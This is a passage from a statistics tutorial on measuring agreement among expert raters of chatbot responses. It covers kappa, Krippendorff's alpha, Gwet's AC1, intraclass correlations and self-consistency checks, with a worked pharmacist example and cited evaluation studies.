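| Cohen's kappa with every tie dropped | 53.0% | 0.66 |

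Raw agreement is the share of conversations on which the pharmacists gave the same verdict, which is (40 + 6 + 22) / 100 = 68%. It is easy to understand, but two pharmacists who never read the responses would also agree some of the time. If each answered at random, with the same totals as in the table, both would pick A in 0.52 × 0.52 = 27.0% of conversations, call a tie in 2.6% and pick B in 10.2%. They would therefore agree on 39.8% by chance.

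Cohen's kappa measures how far the pharmacists got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398) = 0.47

So the pharmacists covered 47% of the distance. This does not mean that they agreed on 47% of the conversations.

Ordinary kappa penalises "A better" against "tie" as heavily as "A better" against "B better", whereas weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights give half credit for each of the 20 conversations where only one pharmacist called a tie, which raises observed agreement to 0.78. Applying the same weights to chance agreement raises it to 0.533, so weighted kappa is 0.53. Quadratic weights give three-quarters credit instead, and weighted kappa is then 0.575. A study that reports weighted kappa therefore has to name the weights.

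Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The pharmacists disagreed on 32% of the conversations. To find the expected disagreement, the analyst puts all 200 verdicts into one pool, which contains 104 for A, 32 ties and 64 for B. Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool differ 60.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.32 / 0.605 = 0.47. This is the nominal version of alpha, which counts all disagreements equally. Other versions account for the order of the answers or the distance between ratings.

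Alpha and kappa are almost the same here because the two pharmacists gave each of the three answers equally often. If Pharmacist 2 called far more ties than Pharmacist 1, alpha would usually be lower than kappa, because kappa's chance agreement is calculated from each rater's own answer rates. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, so it suits larger studies in which each expert judges only some of the conversations.

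Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance level. For each answer, the analyst multiplies the share of verdicts that gave it by the share that did not. The chance level is the sum of these products, divided by the number of possible answers minus one:

(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 2 = 0.301

AC1 is then (0.68 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301) = 0.54. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that they probably guess less often when nearly all their answers are the same. Kappa and AC1 are close for this table, but they differ greatly when one answer is much more common than the others.

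### What to do with ties

If the hospital drops every conversation in which either pharmacist called a tie, 74 remain. The pharmacists agree on 62 of them, or 84%, and kappa rises to 0.66. Most of the improvement comes from removing disagreements, since the 26 dropped conversations include 20 of the 32.

When both pharmacists had a preference, they preferred the same chatbot 84% of the time. This figure does not measure how well they agreed on whether there was a difference at all. They agreed poorly on that, since both called a tie in only six of the 26 conversations where at least one of them did.

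Half credit is a compromise that keeps all 100 conversations and gives 78% agreement. The choice of rule can change the result greatly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports one such rise, from 55.0% to 82.9%. A study should therefore publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can apply the rule they prefer.

### When one answer dominates

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 research papers. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, which gave 908 pairs of verdicts on whether a criticism was correct. The scientists agreed in 85.8% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.28, while AC1 was 0.82.

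Kappa was low because the scientists accepted nearly nine in ten criticisms. Two people who accept that many at random will agree about 80% of the time, so agreement can exceed chance by only about 20 percentage points, and these scientists exceeded it by less than six. AC1's estimate of chance agreement was about 20%. When two raters accept the same share of criticisms and reject the rest, AC1's chance level is 1 minus kappa's.

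Both scientists in the study accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected about 36, and they split on about 129. So of the roughly 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 22%. The scientists agreed well about which criticisms were sound but poorly about which were mistaken. An author deciding whether to ignore a criticism needs experts to agree about which ones are mistaken, and the overall agreement rate of 85.8% doesn't show that this agreement was poor.

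A more extreme case comes from Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a preference that a user has mentioned before. Two annotators checked 400 of the test's situations. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One annotator accepted 397 and the other 394, and none of their three and six rejections concerned the same situation. They therefore agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. Chance agreement was

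(397 × 394 + 3 × 6) / 400² = 97.77%

so kappa was slightly negative, at -0.01.

The same annotators also judged whether the user's preference applied in each situation. They agreed on 99.25% of the situations, only slightly more than before, but kappa was 0.985. "Yes" and "no" were each correct about half the time, so chance agreement was about 50%.

Kappa can also fail when annotators give all or nearly all items the same answer. On another question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so kappa was 0 despite 99.5% agreement. On a third, both annotators gave all 400 items the same answer, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

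Lu and colleagues point out that annotators who agree on the common answer may still disagree on the exceptions. The kappa of -0.01 rests on nine rejections, so it doesn't show that the annotators would disagree about exceptions in general. The researchers would need a sample with more bad requests to find out.

### The case against AC1

Many researchers switch from kappa to AC1 when most ratings fall into one category. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) did so for expert reviews of AI-written answers, because kappa had dropped sharply on the criteria that nearly every answer met. AC1 was 0.83 for whether an answer had an appropriate scope and 0.29 for whether it was fit to publish. AC1 can therefore still show poor agreement when the ratings are more mixed.

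Critics of AC1 object that it corrects for very little chance agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), which tested AI systems on questions about plant images, three people checked the labels on 600 images, and more than 90% of the labels were correct. The checkers agreed on 93.8% of the labels for visual signs of disease, with an AC1 of 0.937, and on 96.3% of the questions and answers, with an AC1 of 0.960. AC1 therefore adds almost no information to the raw agreement here.

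To illustrate the objection, suppose the two pharmacists answer the safety question for 200 responses, and each flags 5% of them as dangerous at random, without reading any. They will agree on about 90.5% of the responses. Kappa is then 0, as it should be for people who are guessing, but AC1 is 0.90.

Now suppose the pharmacists read the responses. Each flags ten of the 200 as dangerous, and both flag the same four. They agree on 188 responses, or 94%. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.37, but AC1 rises only from 0.90 to 0.93, so a hospital that saw only AC1 could hardly tell whether the pharmacists had read the responses.

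A study measures agreement partly to find out whether its raters did their job, so the first case matters even though defenders of AC1 can argue that it is unrealistic because most experts don't flag responses at random. When an answer is rare and important, the hospital learns most from the counts. The pharmacists flagged 16 different responses between them and agreed on four, and the hospital should have someone look at all 16.

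### Ratings and the intraclass correlation

If the pharmacists rate responses from 1 to 5, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It comes in several forms, which can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose the pharmacists rate four responses as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Pharmacist 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

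The two pharmacists rank the responses in exactly the same order, but Pharmacist 2 is always two points stricter. The analyst splits the variation in the ratings into three parts: a variance of 0.33 between responses, a variance of 2 between pharmacists, and an error variance of 0.

A consistency ICC ignores differences in strictness:

responses / (responses + error) = 0.33 / (0.33 + 0) = 1

An absolute-agreement ICC counts them as disagreement:

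responses / (responses + raters + error) = 0.33 / (0.33 + 2 + 0) = 0.14

The choice of ICC depends on how the hospital will use the ratings. If both pharmacists rate every response and the hospital only wants to know which chatbot scores higher, the consistency ICC is appropriate because Pharmacist 2's strictness lowers both chatbots' scores equally. If the hospital accepts only responses rated 4 or more, it needs the absolute-agreement ICC, because Pharmacist 1 would pass all four responses and Pharmacist 2 would pass none.

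Both of these are two-way ICCs, which require the same raters to rate every response. A one-way ICC is for studies in which different people rate each response. The analyst then can't tell whether a low rating comes from a strict rater or a bad response, so all differences between ratings of the same response count as error. For the four responses above, the one-way ICC would be -0.50.

Krippendorff's alpha for ratings also counts differences in strictness between experts as disagreement. The interval version uses squared differences. Here, the two ratings of each response differ by 2, so their squared difference is 4. The average squared difference across all pairs of the eight ratings is 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 4 / 2.86 = −0.40.

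These two pharmacists agree completely about which responses are better, even though alpha is negative. If Pharmacist 2 had given 5, 5, 4 and 4, their views would be opposed, and alpha would also be negative, at -0.75. The consistency ICC distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 for the first and -1 for the second. Anyone who gets a negative alpha should therefore compare the raters' average scores before concluding that they disagree about quality.

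For two raters, the absolute-agreement ICC and quadratic-weighted kappa are nearly the same measure, so reporting both does not confirm a result in two ways. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated both for two specialists who rated 180 chatbot responses about sexually transmitted infections. The two measures matched to two decimal places on all six criteria, from 0.79 for accuracy to 0.95 for whether a patient could act on the advice.

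### One expert or the average of several

An ICC can describe the reliability of one expert's ratings or of the average over several experts. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the first into the second. If r is the reliability of one expert, the reliability of the average of k experts is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, had three specialists rate 120 chatbot responses about a rare disease of the nervous system. For humanity, which covered the patient's feelings and dignity, the ICC for one specialist was 0.535. For the average of all three it was

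3 × 0.535 / (1 + 2 × 0.535) = 0.775

Reliability rose from 0.759 for one specialist to 0.904 for the average of several specialists' ratings. Both figures are correct, but only the first applies if the hospital later asks one specialist to rate new responses alone. If reliability is 0.535 for one specialist, it would take four specialists for the reliability of their average rating to exceed 0.80, and eight for it to exceed 0.90.

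Li and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha and equals the consistency ICC for the raters' average score. For the humanity ratings, it was 0.788, only slightly above the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.775, so the three specialists must have been about equally strict.

Some studies report only the reliability of the experts' average rating. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) had five medical experts rate 35 chatbot answers about laboratory tests. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for the average of the five ratings ranged from 0.567 to 0.633, and the paper describes agreement as high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the equivalent range for a single expert is only 0.21 to 0.26. The paper used a one-way ICC even though the same five experts rated every answer, so some of the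 apparent error may have been differences in the experts' strictness, which a two-way model could have separated out.

The formula assumes that additional experts are as reliable as the current ones and that their errors are independent. Errors are not independent when experts share a preference for long responses.

### A study where the form of the ICC decided the result

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Each conversation got four to eight ratings on each of 18 criteria, and the set of workers varied between conversations. The researchers first calculated a one-way ICC, then fitted a model that estimates how strict each worker is, which is possible because each worker rated ten conversations. The table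 shows four of the criteria.

| Criterion | One-way ICC, one worker | Model with strictness, one worker | Model with strictness, average of about five | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Rapport | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Humanness | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The one-way ICC was zero for 17 of the 18 criteria, which would normally mean that the ratings contained no information about the conversations. But the model that accounted for each worker's strictness showed that the ratings contained some information for every criterion. Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness had masked real agreement between workers about which conversations were better.

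This explanation is doubtful. Their model estimates strictness separately, but the reliability formula still counts it as disagreement, as the absolute-agreement ICC does. Differences in strictness should therefore lower both figures by a similar amount. Alpha, which also counts strictness as disagreement, was 0.28 for accuracy, close to the model's 0.30. A problem in fitting the one-way model seems a more likely cause of the 17 zeros, although the published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

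Researchers who calculated only the one-way ICC would have thrown away usable ratings. An ICC of exactly zero is a reason to plot the ratings and try another measure. But the better figures are still low for a single worker, and even the averaged ratings of five workers had a reliability below 0.50 for rapport and humanness.

### How precise the figure is

The hospital's kappa of 0.47 would have been different with another 100 conversations. An approximate standard error is

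√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100) / (1 − 0.398) = 0.078

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.32 to 0.62. The hospital would need 400 conversations to halve the interval's width. Because the interval is so wide, a kappa of 0.55 on a revised rubric would be only weak evidence of better agreement than the 0.47 on this one.

The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for any of these measures. The analyst draws 100 conversations at random with replacement from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

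Each draw has to keep related items together. Lu and colleagues tested pairs of situations with the same user and request, so they drew whole pairs 5,000 times. For the pharmacists' safety answers, the hospital should draw whole conversations, each with its two responses. Treating the 200 responses as unrelated would probably make the interval too narrow.

The width of a confidence interval can depend as much on the method used to calculate it as on the sample size. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.79 on accuracy with both the ICC and weighted kappa, but the interval for the ICC was 0.73 to 0.84, while the bootstrapped interval for kappa was 0.62 to 0.92. The standard interval for an ICC assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, but most of the accuracy ratings were at the top of the scale, so the wider interval is probably more realistic.

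Estimates of agreement between experts are very imprecise when the experts have reviewed few of the same answers. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, only 82 of 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers had between 11 and 22 answers in common. With 11 answers, a single changed verdict moves raw agreement by nine percentage points. The researchers describe their figures as indicative, and treat each warning about an answer as one expert's opinion instead of a settled finding.

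All these intervals show how the figure might vary if the same experts judged other items, not if the experts changed.

### Why agreement falls when the systems are close

The experts who ranked research reports agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and a calculation shows why. Suppose two pharmacists judge pairs of responses independently. If one response is clearly better and each pharmacist picks it 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. If the responses are nearly equal, each might pick the slightly better one only 60% of the time, and they will agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If each chatbot has the better response half the time, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.04.

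Agreement between experts and an LLM judge also depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, it was 83.7% when the best system was compared with the worst, and 43.4% when the best two were compared. Comparing agreement across studies is therefore risky unless the systems are similarly far apart. A developer could also raise the figure by adding an obviously bad chatbot to the study.

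The intraclass correlation (ICC) for ratings also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the error variance is 0.3 and the variance between responses is 0.7, the consistency ICC is 0.70. If the developer then fixes the worst responses and the variance between responses drops to 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.25 with no change in the raters.

Zhang and colleagues asked each chatbot every question twice and checked whether the two answers got similar scores. For the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.4, the ICC was -0.05 (95% confidence interval -0.40 to 0.31), even though its median score was 5 out of 5. Nearly all its scores were at the top of the scale, so there was hardly any difference between questions to measure. The researchers note that the model's answers may also have varied in quality, and two answers per question are too few to tell.

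Low agreement can still be useful when two chatbots are close in quality. If a hospital's pharmacists can't agree which of two safe chatbots is better, the hospital can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many studies compare their result with a fixed threshold. For Krippendorff's alpha, the usual thresholds are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. They come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Krippendorff and his colleagues used them in the 1960s as a working rule for a study of violence on television, and he later recommended them in his textbook. The researchers did not derive the thresholds from the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

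The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a scale for kappa in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). They themselves called the divisions arbitrary. For the ICC, a common guideline is "poor" below 0.50, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.90 and "excellent" above that.

A result of 0.78 is "good" as an ICC, "substantial" as a kappa, and enough only for tentative conclusions as an alpha. Kim and colleagues applied the kappa scale to both of their measures, so the same verdicts on whether a criticism was correct count as "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The scientists agreed on whether a criticism had enough evidence behind it in 88.0% of cases, which was "slight" by kappa (0.12) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.86). Excluding ties alone could move the pharmacists' agreement from "moderate" to "substantial".

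A fixed threshold also doesn't account for what the judgements are for. The alphas that Steen and Markert found for article summaries were all well below 0.67. But they also split the judgements at random into two halves with no workers or articles in common, and compared the average scores that each half gave to the five sets of summaries. Over 1,000 splits, the average correlation was between 0.91 and 0.98. Together, 60 workers could therefore rank the systems reliably, even though they were too unreliable to judge a single summary.

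The hospital can't run this test with two pharmacists and two chatbots, but it can decide and record before the study what level of disagreement would change its choice. A threshold chosen this way is easier to defend than 0.67, and the hospital can't quietly lower it after seeing the result.

### Which measure to report

| Data | What to report |
|---|---|
| Comparisons by two experts | The full table of verdicts, raw agreement, and kappa with ties as a separate answer. Linearly weighted kappa if a tie against a preference is half a disagreement. |
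| Comparisons by three or more experts, or with missing verdicts | Average raw agreement between pairs of experts, and nominal alpha. |
| Preferences on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" | Weighted kappa for two experts or ordinal alpha for more, with the weights named. |
| Yes/no answers where one answer is rare | All four counts, and the share of flagged responses that both experts flagged. Kappa and AC1 together, never AC1 alone. |
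| Ratings where every expert rated every response | Two-way ICC. Absolute agreement if there is a pass mark, consistency if only the order matters. |
| Ratings where different experts rated each response | One-way ICC or interval alpha. A model that estimates strictness if each expert rated many responses. |
| Scores averaged over several experts | The ICC for one expert and for the average, with the number of experts. |

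Each agreement figure needs a confidence interval and the number of items it is based on. Agreement also depends on the unit of judgement. When the annotators in *PairPref* marked which of four chatbot replies were acceptable, they agreed on 87.7% of individual replies but on the whole set of four in only 62% of situations. A laboratory that needs the whole set to be right should report agreement on the whole set, which here is 62%.

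For its 100 comparisons, the hospital would report the table of verdicts, 68% agreement and a kappa of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.62). It would also report that the pharmacists agreed on 84% of the 74 conversations in which both had a preference. Agreement on safety matters more to patients than any of the coefficients, and here the hospital would report that the pharmacists flagged 16 responses between them and agreed on four.

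## Measuring whether an expert is consistent

The pharmacists preferred different chatbots in 12 of the 74 conversations in which both had a preference. These disagreements could come from different standards or from inconsistency in each pharmacist's own verdicts. If each would repeat only 84% of her verdicts a month later, the pharmacists agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself, and their standards may not differ. Most of the 12 disagreements come from different standards if each would repeat 98% of her verdicts.

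### How slips limit agreement

Suppose an expert has a settled preference in every pair but gives the opposite verdict with probability e, because she is tired or has skimmed a response. If she judges the same pair twice, her verdicts match when she slips neither time or both times:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

When an expert's error rate e is 10%, she agrees with herself 82% of the time. Two pharmacists who each pick the better response 90% of the time also agree with each other 82% of the time. In general, two experts with the same settled preferences and the same error rate agree with each other as often as each agrees with herself.

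If two experts slip at different rates, e₁ and e₂, they can agree on at most (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ of the pairs. Suppose Pharmacist 1 slips 1% of the time and Pharmacist 2 slips 10% of the time. Pharmacist 1 then repeats 98% of their own verdicts, Pharmacist 2 repeats 82%, and the two can agree with each other on about 89% at most. Because this limit depends on both rates, the hospital has to test both pharmacists.

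The model assumes that there are only two answers, that slips are independent, and that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. In practice, experts probably change their minds mostly on close pairs. An expert who chooses at random on 12% of pairs and always gives the same answer on the rest also has a self-agreement of 94%. If her colleague chooses at random on a different 12%, the two will agree on only 88% of pairs, even though their settled preferences never conflict.

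### Repeating items after a delay

To measure how often each pharmacist agrees with herself, the hospital shows her some of the same conversations again. If she repeats 85% of her verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95% with 20 repeats, from 71% to 93% with 40, and from 77% to 91% with 100. Twenty repeats would be enough to identify a pharmacist who is mostly guessing, and 40 per pharmacist would give the hospital a usable estimate.

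The hospital should choose the repeats at random, as it does the shared conversations, and hide them among new ones. Repeating only the conversations on which the pharmacists disagreed would select the closest calls and make both pharmacists look less consistent than they are.

The usual rule is that the delay between the two rounds must be long enough to prevent recall and short enough that no real change occurs. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Jebsen-Taylor Hand Function Test* includes this rule and uses a six-day delay for a test of hand movement. For the pharmacists, the rubric and the official guidance on the medicines must stay the same between rounds.

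*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* (Berger, van der Linde et al., 2026) compares four studies in which pharmacists twice rated how much a colleague's advice on a patient's treatment mattered. For clinical impact, the intraclass correlation between a pharmacist's two sets of ratings was 0.76 after seven days, 0.74 after 14 days, and 0.79 and 0.82 in the two studies with a one-month gap. If remembering the first ratings had strongly affected the second, the correlation should have been highest after seven days. It wasn't, but the studies used different cases in different countries, so the comparison is inconclusive.

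Two to four weeks is a reasonable delay between rounds, but a pharmacist may still remember a striking mistake, such as a response that recommended ibuprofen to a man on warfarin. After each verdict in the second round, the hospital can ask whether she remembers the conversation, then calculate self-agreement separately for the conversations she doesn't remember.

### SciArena's repeat votes

Zhao and colleagues checked whether SciArena's expert voters agreed with each other and with their own earlier votes, using votes from the platform's first phase. The voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues checked 400 examples, 100 from each of four fields. A second expert with a closely related research background judged each example, and experts also judged examples again at least two weeks after their first vote.

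The last two columns of the table apply the slip model to the published figures.

| Field | Agreement between experts (kappa) | Self-agreement (kappa) | Implied slips | Pairs with opposite settled preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% (0.76) | 94% (0.91) | 3% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 87% (0.82) | 91% (0.89) | 5% | 5% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% (0.70) | 96% (0.94) | 2% | 20% |
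| Engineering | 82% (0.75) | 93% (0.91) | 4% | 13% |
| Average | 82% (0.76) | 94% (0.91) | 3% | 14% |

A self-agreement of 94% implies that about 3% of the experts' votes were mistakes by their own standards. If they had all shared one standard, two experts would have disagreed on 6% of the pairs. They disagreed on 18%, so about two thirds of the disagreement came from differing standards.

To estimate how often the standards conflicted, let d be the share of pairs on which two experts have opposite settled preferences. They agree on such a pair only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 6% of the time:

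0.82 = 0.94 × (1 − d) + 0.06 × d

This gives a d of about 14%. The estimate is approximate because SciArena's voters could also choose "tie" or "both bad", whereas the model allows only two answers.

The average combines fields that differ widely. In healthcare, experts agreed with themselves only four percentage points more often than with each other, and with 100 examples that gap could be chance. In the humanities and social sciences, the gap was 18 points. Experts in those fields repeated their own verdicts most reliably but agreed with each other least, so more careful voting would barely have raised their agreement with each other.

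The 94% self-agreement would be inflated if experts remembered their earlier votes. If they repeated half of their votes from memory, their self-agreement on the other half would be 88%, which implies a slip rate of about 6%. Slips could explain all the disagreement between experts only if true self-agreement were 82%, which would mean that experts repeated two thirds of their votes from memory. That seems unlikely after two weeks, so the experts probably did have different standards, even if the 3% estimate of the slip rate is too low.

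"Standards" in this model includes any habit that repeats itself, such as always preferring the longer answer.

### Other experts who judged twice

Few other studies have had experts score the same chatbot responses twice. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), a consultant orthodontist scored 60 responses about the risks and benefits of treatment that combines braces with jaw surgery. Four weeks later, the consultant rescored 20 of them in a new random order. A second researcher scored all 60.

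Berger and colleagues tested many more experts, but on written patient cases rather than chatbot responses. They recruited 79 pharmacists from 56 German hospitals. Each rated 20 cases for the clinical, economic and organisational impact of a pharmacist's advice, then rated them again 14 days later in a different order.

| Material and quality | Same expert twice | Different experts |
|---|---|---|
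| Chatbot responses: accuracy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot responses: trustworthiness of the information | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot responses: overall quality | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Patient cases: clinical impact | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Patient cases: economic impact | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Patient cases: organisational impact | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The figures for chatbot responses are kappas. For patient cases, they are ICCs for a pharmacist's agreement with themselves and Krippendorff's alphas for agreement between pharmacists. The ICCs and alphas are roughly comparable because both count differences in strictness as disagreement.

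The orthodontist's scores matched the second researcher's about as well as they matched the orthodontist's own earlier scores, so there is no sign that the two used different standards. For accuracy, the match with the second researcher was closer than the match with the earlier scores. This is probably chance, because with only 20 repeats, one changed score moves raw agreement by five percentage points.

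Like SciArena's humanities experts, the German pharmacists each had fairly steady standards, but these differed from one pharmacist to the next. The 31 with at least ten years of experience agreed with each other slightly less than the whole group did. Only 61 of the 79 pharmacists completed the repeat ratings, and they may have been the more careful ones, so the self-consistency figures could be too high.

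Data on how often experts agree with their own earlier judgements are rare. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, write that figures on human self-consistency are "completely missing" from existing benchmarks for generated text. They cite a 2021 survey of 135 papers, only 18% of which analysed agreement of any kind. They point out that human self-consistency would give an upper limit on what to expect from LLM judges. Without that limit, a laboratory can't tell whether a judge that matches its experts 80% of the time is poor or nearly as good as possible.

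### Swapping left and right

A pharmacist who picks the left-hand response whenever she is unsure will look consistent if the repeats show the responses on the same sides as before. The hospital should therefore swap the sides in half of the repeats. If she prefers the same response in 18 of 20 repeats when the sides stay the same, but in only 12 of 20 when they are swapped, position is probably influencing her choices.

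If an expert judges the same pair again with the sides reversed and switches chatbots, she has picked the same side twice. Ordinary slips would produce left-left and right-right about equally often, so a clear excess of left-left verdicts helps to confirm that she tends to favour the left.

An LLM judge can repeat its own verdicts consistently and still favour responses in one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 models and ran a repeat test on 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts most consistently, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot conversations, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repetition and chose one position about 63% of the time.

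### Contradictory chains

If an expert prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three judgements. Statisticians call this pattern a circular triad. An analyst can look for circular triads without asking the expert to repeat any comparisons, as long as the expert has compared every pair among at least three responses.

Suppose the hospital had five chatbots, A to E, and Pharmacist 1 compared all ten pairs of responses to one question. A wins four comparisons, B, C and D win two each, and E wins none. The five responses form ten triads. In any consistent triad, exactly one response beats the other two, so a response with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 consistent triads. This gives 6 for A, 1 each for B, C and D, and 0 for E, a total of 9. The remaining triad, B, C and D, must be circular, because each of them beat E and one of the other two.

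Kendall's coefficient of consistence compares the number of circular triads with the largest number possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the maximum for n responses as n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For five responses it is 5, so the coefficient is

1 − 1/5 = 0.8

A coefficient of 1 means no circular triads, and 0 means as many as possible. Someone who chose at random in each comparison of five responses would score 0.8 or higher, meaning at most one circular triad, in 240 of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts (23%), so the hospital would need to combine the results from many questions before drawing a conclusion.

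Circular triads also reveal fewer slips than repeats do. An expert with one fixed order who slips with probability e will produce circular triads at a rate of e(1 − e), half the rate at which she contradicts herself on a repeat. At SciArena's average self-agreement, that would be only three circular triads in 100. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that a test based on circular triads had limited power to detect departures from a single ranking.

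A chain of preferences can be circular without any mistake by the expert, when different qualities decide different pairs. Suppose the pharmacist prefers whichever of two responses is better on at least two qualities, and three responses rank as follows.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

An expert might prefer response A to B for safety and clarity, B to C for safety and completeness, and C to A for completeness and clarity. These verdicts form a circular triad, yet she might give the same three next month. Repeating the comparisons can help to explain a circular triad, because one caused by a slip will usually disappear, while one caused by how she weighs qualities will return. Pokharel and colleagues treat contradictions within a set of verdicts and changes between sets as separate problems.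 In their tests of language models that ranked people for housing or emergency care, Llama produced the fewest circular triads, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

Experts can share the same circular triad. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), which asked people to compare the apparent distance of virtual objects, notes that participants can agree closely with one another even when each participant's choices are contradictory, and that contradictions are common when the items are similar.

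Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, counts an expert's judgements as inconsistent if the expert calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. This rule raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four responses from two to four, so Kendall's formula no longer applies. The rule is strict, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

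### Checking the overall choice against the expert's own scores

Another way to check consistency is to compare an expert's preferences with her scores for each response on separate criteria. If Pharmacist 2 marks A as safe and B as dangerous, then prefers B, she has either made a mistake or valued something else more than safety. The hospital can read her written reason to find out which. A mistake is more likely if she prefers a response that she scored worse on every criterion, because no weighting of those criteria would justify the choice.

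A looser match between an expert's overall rankings and their scores on each criterion is harder to interpret, because experts can weigh the criteria differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compared the two for experts who judged research reports. One expert's rankings most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while another's gave much more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. Both could be consistent by their own standards. These profiles are rough, since no expert scored reports for more than ten questions.

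The table gives the cost of each check to the hospital, at five minutes a comparison.

| Check | What it can reveal | Extra work for each pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 40 conversations after two to four weeks | Slips and changes of mind | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Reverse the sides in half of the repeats | A habit of choosing one side | None beyond the repeats |
| Add a third response to 20 conversations | Circular triads | 40 comparisons, up to 3 hours 20 minutes |
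| Compare the overall choice with her safety answers | Choices that conflict with her own scores | None, because the screen already collects both |

Measuring consistency costs far more with longer material. At the pay and speed of the experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 40 repeated rankings of three reports would take about 32 hours and cost nearly $1,000. Scoring the reports on separate criteria as well would raise the cost of each ranking from about $25 to $47.

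### Repeated runs of LLM judges

Repeating verdicts is much cheaper with an LLM judge, so researchers have done it far more often. The results depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0, the output should be nearly the same each time. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times at this setting with three different prompts, and the lowest agreement between runs was 95.5%.

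Haldar and Hockenmaier left the models' randomness on and found much lower figures on MT-Bench. Over three runs, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56 for three openly available models. Qwen 3, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude, on weak evidence, that turning off the randomness makes model judges less accurate. Qwen 3's accuracy at judging whether summaries were factually consistent with their source texts fell only from 79.4% to 79.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy to 80.6%.

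Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, with randomness on. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that question. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so most of the instability came from a minority of questions. The responses were deliberately close in quality. Their order varied at random between runs, so some of the changes reflect position rather than chance.

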